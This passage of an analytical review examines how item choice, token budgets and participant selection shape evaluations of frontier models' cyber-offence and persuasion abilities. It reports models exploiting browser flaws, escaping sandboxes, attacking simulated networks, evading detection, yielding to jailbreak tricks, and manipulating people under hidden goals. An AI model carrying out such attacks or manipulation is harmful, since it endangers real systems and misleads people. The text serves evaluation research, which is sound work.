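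OpenAI shared this concern and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first score and 3.4 times its second. The second ratio better indicates what a determined attacker could get from each model, because an attacker wouldn't have to stop at 300 turns.

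Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% has at least three possible causes. The first is that Astra may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. The case in which it recalled a different flaw shows that it remembers some vulnerabilities, but not how often its success depended on memory.

The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI required models to achieve code execution in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8, and newer versions may have better defences.

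Finally, OpenAI acknowledges that some of the new flaws may be unexploitable under the test's rules. If only 13 of the 20 were exploitable, Astra's score would be 60% of the achievable maximum. Unexploitable flaws would explain the whole drop only if about 8 of the 20 were exploitable and Astra succeeded on those every time.

OpenAI's scoring method may also explain part of the drop. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws equals 7.8 flaws, which is not a whole number, so it probably averages several attempts, whereas the 100% combines the best results of five. Combining five attempts would raise the 39% to about 92% if Astra had the same chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, but would not raise it at all if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on others. OpenAI could clarify how much the scoring method matters by publishing the results for each flaw.

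To help separate exposure from difficulty, an evaluator could select flaws by the same rule from every month of the past two years and compare Astra's success rate on flaws published before and after its training data ended. A sharp fall after that date would suggest exposure. If the rate stayed similar, the new flaws would probably be harder than those in ExploitBench or less often exploitable. This test would need many more than 20 flaws, because a score of 39% on a sample that small has a margin of error of about 21 points.

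Astra may still be dangerous despite its lower score on new flaws. During the test, it discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. Discovering unknown flaws is central to OpenAI's Critical threshold, but neither version of ExploitBench was built to measure it. OpenAI also relied on experts, who saw the model find new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the hardest challenges in a test with no planted flaws.

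### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5

The choice of test items also affected a public argument about two models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber capability when it announced the model in April 2026. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Many of the tests first used to compare the models were close to saturated, so they could show little difference. Some of the sceptical evaluators had also tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview. They were right that it was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

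Epoch AI then combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer ones that weren't saturated, into one index. It lowered the maximum possible score on CyberGym to 95% and on ExploitGym to 65% to allow for faulty or unexploitable items. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The size of the lead is uncertain because the 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's gain came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a test on financial contracts that run on a blockchain. The cap on ExploitGym mattered less, since Epoch AI got similar results with any cap of 50% or more.

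Even these unsaturated tests disagree about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The table shows the number of flaws each model exploited.

| Flaws and rule | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, all 898 flaws | 157 | 120 |
| Ordinary programs only (520) | 107 | 71 |
| V8 only (185) | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel only (193) | 12 | 22 |
| All 898, counting any flaw the model used | 226 | 210 |
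| Solved tasks repeated with defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitBench, main setup (41) | 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead is small when any flaw counts and large when the defences are on. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three kinds of software. Keeping only the kernel flaws as a hard subset would have reversed the ranking, though there were so few successes that the reversal may be due to chance.

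Keeping only the flaws that one model failed to solve would have put the other model ahead, because the two solved only 91 of the same flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 3.9% of the 741 flaws that Mythos Preview failed to solve, and Mythos Preview solved 8.5% of the 778 that GPT-5.5 failed to solve.

The results support Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview was better at developing exploits, especially against defended software, but they don't provide a single estimate of how much better. The results with defences on are the most relevant to claims about attacks on up-to-date browsers. Old or badly configured systems may lack such defences, and the models' results were closer without them.

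### What the curl project shows about other software

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with the model, included a naturally hard test in curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data. Curl is one of the most heavily audited software projects in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than the earlier tools.

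This works much like difficulty filtering. The people and tools that had audited curl acted as a panel, and the project had fixed the flaws they found, so only flaws that all of them had missed were left for Mythos Preview to find. Nobody knows how many there were, so its success rate is unknown. The model found one flaw, which would be a success rate of 100% if only one remained and 2% if 50 did.

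Suppose two projects each start with 100 flaws, and earlier tools can find 95 of the flaws in each. The first project's developers have run those tools and fixed what they found, while the second project has never been audited. A new model that can find the same 95 flaws and one more will find 1 flaw in the first project and 96 in the second. An evaluator who tested the model only on the first project would learn almost nothing about how many flaws an attacker could find in the second.

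An attacker could already have found 95 of the second project's flaws with the earlier tools, so the new model adds only one. The curl result is therefore some evidence against a large uplift over earlier tools in finding flaws, but it is no evidence that less audited software is safe from the new model or the earlier tools. The evidence about uplift comes from only one project. The new model might also find the same flaws faster or more cheaply, which would matter to an attacker choosing among thousands of neglected projects.

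The share of false alarms also depends on the target. Only one of the model's five reports on curl was correct. If the same model found 20 flaws in a less audited project and again raised four false alarms, it would look far more reliable, with 20 of its 24 reports (83%) correct.

Across 21 other notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This is consistent with most software having more undiscovered flaws than curl. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. An evaluator could separate the model's skill from the effect of spending by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same projects, some heavily audited and some never audited, and having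 specialists check every report.

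## Long cyber tasks and simulated networks: difficulty, budgets and missing defences

Besides exploiting a known flaw, an attacker may have to find a way into a network, move between machines and recover from mistakes, which can take a skilled person days. Evaluators test these abilities with long tasks and simulated networks, and often rank the tasks by how long a human expert would need. This ranking doesn't depend on which models fail. But few of AISI's tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, and a model may fail a long task only because the evaluator stopped it too soon.

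### Fitting a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, at which the model succeeds at a set rate, usually 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates horizons from a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each testing skills such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

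The institute then fits a curve to the model's success rates. A simple version is the item response formula with human time as the measure of difficulty:

1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and s is how sharply success falls with each doubling of task length. The 80% horizon is h divided by 2 to the power of 1.386/s. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 46 minutes when s is 1, but only 18 minutes when s is 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon even though one is much less reliable on short tasks.

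AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes).

Difficulty filtering would distort a time horizon. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If an evaluator drops 60 of those 80 because older models also solve them, the same model solves only 20 of the remaining 40, and one hour becomes its 50% horizon.

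### Revised estimates of the doubling time

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. METR's results for software engineering implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

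The estimate also depends on how many tokens the models may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. At the midpoints of these ranges (45 and 79 days), a horizon would grow about 17-fold in six months with the larger budget and about 5-fold with the smaller one.

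Even 91 days is much shorter than 4.7 months, probably because the later analysis covers a more recent period. Anyone quoting a doubling time should therefore state the period it covers and the token limit.

### Six tasks at the top of the scale

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human timings for those six. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

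More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't make the estimate much more certain, because the main question is how a model would do on other long tasks. If a model could solve only 70% of all tasks this long, there would still be about a 12% chance that it could solve all six in a random sample.

Errors in the human times also change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from 30 minutes to 8 hours in 19 months, which is four doublings, or one every 4.8 months. If experts would need only 4 hours for the tasks labelled as 8 hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every 6.3 months.

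AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation, because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite. AISI had earlier warned that without the 2.5 million token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

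The two-hour figure looks surprisingly low, given that GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with the same budget. The fit could produce such a low estimate if models failed some shorter tasks while solving longer ones. AISI acknowledges that some tasks people do quickly are hard for models, so human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

### When failure means too small a budget

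A token limit makes tests cheaper and easier to compare, but it can also make a model fail tasks it could otherwise solve. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models from November 2025 and earlier much higher token limits than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

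Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a developer's safety policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, the model would reach that level at about 14 million tokens, and a test limited to 2 million would miss it.

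Even with the larger budget of 50 million tokens, runs cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, an attacker would spend about $33 per success. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that a model's successful attempts at a given task use fairly similar numbers of tokens. If a task needs about 30 million tokens, ten separate attempts of 3 million each will probably all fail.

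Longer tasks also need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, judging by the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2.5 million would have seen all of those models fail.

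But budget probably doesn't explain every failure. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times the budget should let a model complete tasks at least 20 times as long. One recent model's 80% horizon grew only sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours. At some point, the model may lack a necessary skill or lose track of its plan.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting success rates across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Before using a failure to rule out a capability, a developer should therefore show that more tokens had stopped helping.

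### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It reports results for three, listed here from least to most difficult.

| Network | What it simulates | Route planted by AISI | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network | Yes | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
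| Zero Energy | A company doing sensitive research | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines. The Mythos Preview results in the table come from a newer version of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success on each step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore double the number of complete attacks.

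It is uncertain which of the first two networks is harder. No model completed Cooling Tower until the newer version of Mythos Preview did, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts there, compared with 6 of 10 on the other network. But two equally difficult networks would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The choice between narrow tasks and a network can also change how far behind a model seems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't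 keep to a long plan. The gap matters because it suggests how long defenders have before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

### What the models faced in Zero Energy

AISI wanted Zero Energy to be more like a carefully secured network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design went through threat modelling (an analysis of how attackers might strike) and a security review. Because AISI hadn't deliberately built in an attack route, it couldn't be sure in advance that an attack was possible. A success proves that a route existed, but if every model had failed, AISI wouldn't have known whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no route.

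Success rates alone did not distinguish the two Astra models, but cost per success did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

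Several conditions limit what the Astra results show:

- AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

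Turning off the safeguards is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring and account bans could reduce that chance.

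The missing security team could make a large difference. Suppose an attack involves 40 actions, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of detecting each one. An attack that always succeeds in an unwatched network would then escape detection only 13% of the time. A model that had to avoid detection might act more quietly, so Zero Energy gives little indication of the real figure.

The setup error has less effect on the comparison with The Last Ones, because that attack also starts after the attacker has gained access. But because of the error, the Zero Energy results don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

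Without real users, the network is easier to navigate, but an attacker has no one to deceive. Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones and a better test for claims about carefully designed networks, but The Last Ones may be more realistic for claims about small organisations with weak security.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence that it can reliably defeat this network under these conditions. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI repeated one task 12 times. One attempt on each of 12 different networks would have been better evidence of how widely the ability applies, but Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure.

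### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current commercial and open-source products instead of a simulated company. Irregular gives the model an objective that a program can check, and does not plant a flaw in the product. It had sorted the 226 challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
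|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Except at the Elite level, these predictions were a poor guide to how well the models did. Sol did about equally well on the other three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. An evaluator who kept only the Hard challenges would have reported nearly the same score and gap for Astra as on the full suite, but one who kept only the Elite challenges would have seen no improvement.

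Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. One of the most serious flaws let it run commands through a popular database system. It also ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

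The failures are harder to interpret. Elite challenges have no planted flaws, so some may have no known solution, and a larger budget might have helped on others. Astra's failures are therefore weak evidence that it can't solve these challenges, though they do limit what Irregular can claim it did.

On another set of Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate at evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. Astra scored 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. If the evasion tasks resemble hiding from a security team, Astra may have improved least at the ability that Zero Energy did not test.

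### OpenAI's reasons for the Critical rating

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September 2026 after combining public and private benchmarks with expert-led tests. It had rated earlier models, including Sol, as High. A model qualifies as Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

The expert-led tests were more relevant than ExploitBench, which supplies known flaws. Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

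These results are good evidence that Astra can defeat some strong defences, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" systems without human help. OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system, and doesn't say how much the experts contributed. The failures Irregular reported on fully hardened targets also cast doubt on the broader claim, although the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

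Zero Energy is better evidence of the other ability. The Astra models received no human help, and AISI reports that they did original security research, testing their own ideas and building their own tools. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating because the models devised and completed a new attack on a hardened target.

That seems a reasonable judgement, and the rating requires only one sufficient ability. The main doubt is whether a network with nobody defending it should count as hardened. Rerunning Zero Energy with an active security team would test this directly, and starting some runs outside the network would show whether the models can complete the attack without being given a foothold.

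## Persuasion tests: how the choice of topics and participants sets the effect

The difficulty of an item in a persuasion test depends on both the topic and the participant. The obstacle is the participant's existing opinion, so the same topic can be easy with one person and hard with another. A simulated network, by contrast, presents the same obstacles to every model that attacks it.

Persuasion tests usually measure attitude change, the difference between a participant's rating of a statement before and after someone tries to persuade them. For comparison, researchers give a separate group a control message, a text or conversation that usually doesn't argue for the statement. The effect of persuasion is the attitude change in the persuaded group minus the change in the control group. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains when researchers ask again weeks or months later.

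### Room to move and drift

Someone whose support for a policy is already 95 out of 100 can move at most 5 points further, however good the argument, so including many people who already agree lowers the measured effect. Someone at 50 has much more room to move, and may have thought so little about the topic that a few facts are enough to change their view.

People chosen for extreme answers also return towards their usual opinion without any persuasion, which is another case of regression to the mean. If an evaluator recruits people who usually rate a statement at 70 but rate it at 80 when recruited, a useless argument against the statement will seem to have lowered their rating by 10 points.

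The same drift can hide an effect in the other direction. If a model argues for the statement and adds 5 points, the group averages 75 on the second rating, and the argument seems to have backfired. A control group chosen in the same way would fall to 70, so comparing the two groups shows the gain of 5 points.

### Topics chosen because opinions are unsettled

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic chose 28 topics, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, on which it expected people to have less hardened views. It wrote two opposing claims for each topic, 56 in all. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour and rated it again. Most raised their rating by one point or left it unchanged. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, and the arguments of Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive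 as those written by people.

These topics work well for comparing models, because every model's effect might have been near zero on topics where people hold entrenched views. But they also make the size of the effect a poor guide to how well the models would persuade people about abortion or immigration.

The control was also weak. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their ratings. People are certain of such facts and would probably give the same rating twice, so this doesn't show how much their ratings of an unfamiliar policy would change without a persuasive argument. A better control would have asked people to rate the same 56 claims before and after reading a neutral text.

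*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The public policy part used three real policies per country. In the finance and health parts, people chose between fictitious products (investment funds in one, food supplements in the other), so they could have no earlier opinion of the products themselves.

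Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and, in some cases, instructions to use manipulative techniques. The control group read flip cards that argued for one side. The model did best against the cards in finance and worst in health. In one health comparison, it did worse than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues found the cards unusually effective in health, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from focus groups.

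A persuasive control message changes what the result measures. Suppose a model gets 30% of people to switch sides. The odds ratio is 1.7 if the one-sided flip cards get 20% to switch, and 8.1 if a neutral message gets 5%. The first ratio measures the advantage of a conversation over the flip cards, and the second is closer to the full effect of the model.

The results also depend on where participants start. Akbulut and colleagues counted a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side. A shift of 10 points flips everyone who starts at 45 and nobody who starts at 30. People who already leaned the model's way could only strengthen their view, which was counted separately. Separating the two groups is better than averaging them, but two studies with equally persuasive models could still report very different numbers of flips if their participants started at different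 points.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These tests combined the experimental conditions, so they show that people in the three countries changed their minds at different rates, but they don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards differed. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a result from British participants applies in India.

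Instructing the model to manipulate people changed its behaviour more than it changed their beliefs. On policy topics, the instructions raised the share of responses containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the model changed people's beliefs about equally often with or without the instructions. An evaluator who selected conversations for their manipulative language might therefore miss many of the conversations that changed beliefs.

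### Topics spread over a range

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared debate topics of low, medium and high opinion strength. Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and the opponent either did or didn't have personal information about them.

According to an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers began with 60 topics, dropped the 10 on which people agreed most, and then dropped the 20 hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength into three groups of ten. Whether to keep the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions was a high-strength one.

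Grouping the topics lets readers see whether an effect holds for stronger opinions. But the filter removed views that nearly everyone shares, such as the view that attacking strangers is wrong, so the high-strength group covers only divisive questions. The removed views can be among the hardest to change.

In the largest experiment, which used far more topics, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100. With so many issues, a few unusually easy ones can't have produced these averages, but the averages don't show how the effect differed between entrenched and weak views.

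The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so tests like Anthropic's probably understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. Telling the models to provide information raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. A model may therefore persuade people more easily on topics where it can cite many facts or invent plausible ones.

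### People chosen because they believe

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) selected participants by their beliefs and let them choose the topic. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and the researchers excluded anyone who rated their belief in it below 50 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

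Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The control groups' belief fell by only 1% and 3%, so drift explains little of the result. Drift may have been small partly because people gave both ratings in one sitting and could remember their first answer. It is likely to be larger in a follow-up weeks later, so a study of whether the effect lasts needs a control group then too.

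*Science* later warned that the paper's researchers had applied their criteria for screening participants inconsistently and that the public data contained stray rows (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The detailed figures given here come from the original article. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

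A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), supports the idea that models persuade people more easily on topics where they can use facts. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points when the model could give facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade. It fell much less when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Warning people that the model would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

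### Whether entrenched views move less

Costello and colleagues used two measures of how firmly people held their theory, and the effect varied differently with each. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 points. But the effect followed a U-shaped curve as belief ratings rose, so a rating of 95 is not a reliable sign that someone is hard to persuade.

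Later studies also disagree about whether people's initial opinions predict how much they change. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a model argued with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those who believed the claims most strongly shifted the most, but they also had the most room to shift. *Tailored Truths* (2025), which used topics such as space tourism and lab-grown meat, found that people's initial opinion didn't significantly predict how much they changed.

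*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement (the 75th). The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move. AI also persuaded 48% of opponents to support the policy, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

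These results don't separate room to move from resistance. An evaluator could do so by taking people who all rate a statement at 30, asking how important the issue is to them, and comparing how far the ratings move among those who care a lot and those who don't. Both groups would have the same room to move, so a difference would reflect how firmly they hold the view, or something else associated with caring about the issue.

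The direction of the argument also affects which participants can show an effect. A test of whether a model can spread conspiracy theories would find little if it used committed believers, whose belief has little room to rise. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were uncertain about. Models could substantially raise or lower participants' belief. This is good evidence that models can mislead undecided people, though GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

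Even on an easy topic, persuasion can have a small effect outside an experiment of this kind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used universal basic income as its topic, partly because it offered many openings in conversation. A single conversation that openly argued against participants' views moved those views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of that effect. The topic was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how directly people engaged with it.

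### Which effect matters for which risk

Suppose a model moves weak views by 10 points and entrenched ones by 2. A test would measure an effect of 2 points if it used only entrenched views, 10 if it used only weak ones, and 6 if it used an even mix. All three results are correct. Which one a developer should use depends on the harm being evaluated.

In a close election, people near the middle are the most likely to change their vote. Suppose people vote for a candidate if they rate that candidate above 50. A fifth of voters have weak views spread evenly between 40 and 60, and the rest have entrenched views below 20 or above 80. If the model talked to everyone, it would win over only half of the voters with weak views, or 10% of all voters. The average effect across the electorate would be 3.6 points, which gives little idea of how many votes would change.

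The effect on an election is smaller because the model reaches only some voters and its effect on them fades. If the model talks to 1% of voters and 10% of those switch, 0.1% of all voters switch and the margin between two candidates changes by 0.2 percentage points. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 4 of the 10 points remain on polling day, the change in the margin falls to 0.08 points. The weak-view result is the right starting point for this risk, but a change this small would decide only a very close election unless the model reached many more people.

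How long the effect lasts may also depend on the topic. Costello and colleagues found no significant decline over two months in their effect on belief in conspiracy theories. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months. The studies differ in many other ways, but a developer still can't assume that persuasion about an election would last as long as persuasion about conspiracy theories.

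Fraud also tends to involve weak views, because the victim often knows nothing about the person or product. Google DeepMind's fictitious funds are a fairly good stand-in for this. A fraud test should measure whether people pay. Whether the persuasion lasts matters less, because a victim who has doubts the next day has already lost the money. Hackenburg and colleagues tested payments by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A small donation to a well-known charity is still much easier to ask for than someone's savings.

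Attitude change may be a poor substitute for such a measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of only 0.18 between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. With eight strategies, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could still be strong, but a developer who wants to rule out a risk of fraud can't assume a strong one.

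Someone recruiting for violence needs only a few people and can look for those who already sympathise. The 2-point result seems the relevant one for recruitment because most people's opposition to violence is entrenched, but it is an average. It could mean that everyone moved slightly or, far more dangerously, that 4% of people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move at all.

Only a very large study could rule out such rare changes. If none of 1,000 participants makes a large shift, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in every million the model talks to. Researchers also can't ethically try to make participants violent. They could instead report the full distribution of attitude change on a harmless but firmly held view, and look separately at people who start out undecided. That would be only indirect evidence. A small average effect shouldn't count as ruling out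 this risk.

### Who the human persuaders are

Developers sometimes report that a model is as persuasive as people, but that result depends on which people wrote the competing arguments. In its 2024 study, Anthropic randomly assigned three participants to write arguments for each claim and offered a bonus for the most persuasive. It acknowledged that the participants weren't experts in persuasion. Claude 3 Opus's arguments therefore matched the average argument by paid non-experts, on topics chosen because opinions on them seemed easy to change.

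Anthropic also averaged the model's score across four prompts, although the one that let the model invent facts was the most persuasive overall. Someone running a disinformation campaign would use the most persuasive prompt, so the comparison probably understates how persuasive the model would be in that case.

Hackenburg and colleagues show how much the choice of participants changes the measured effect. The effects in the table are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation.

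| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | A sample representative of Britain | 4.7 |
| Selected crowd workers | About the top tenth of 1,154 people in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | The same debaters after practice with the AI | 9.7 |

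The AI led the random workers by 8.2 points and the uncoached debaters by 4.6. A developer who tested only the random workers would have reported a lead almost twice as large as the lead over the debaters. The tournament winners' score is fair because the researchers measured it in new conversations rather than in the tournament that selected them.

The debaters also chose the ten issues that every group used, picking those they expected to argue best. This should have favoured the debaters, which makes the AI's lead more convincing. The lead still varied by issue, from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

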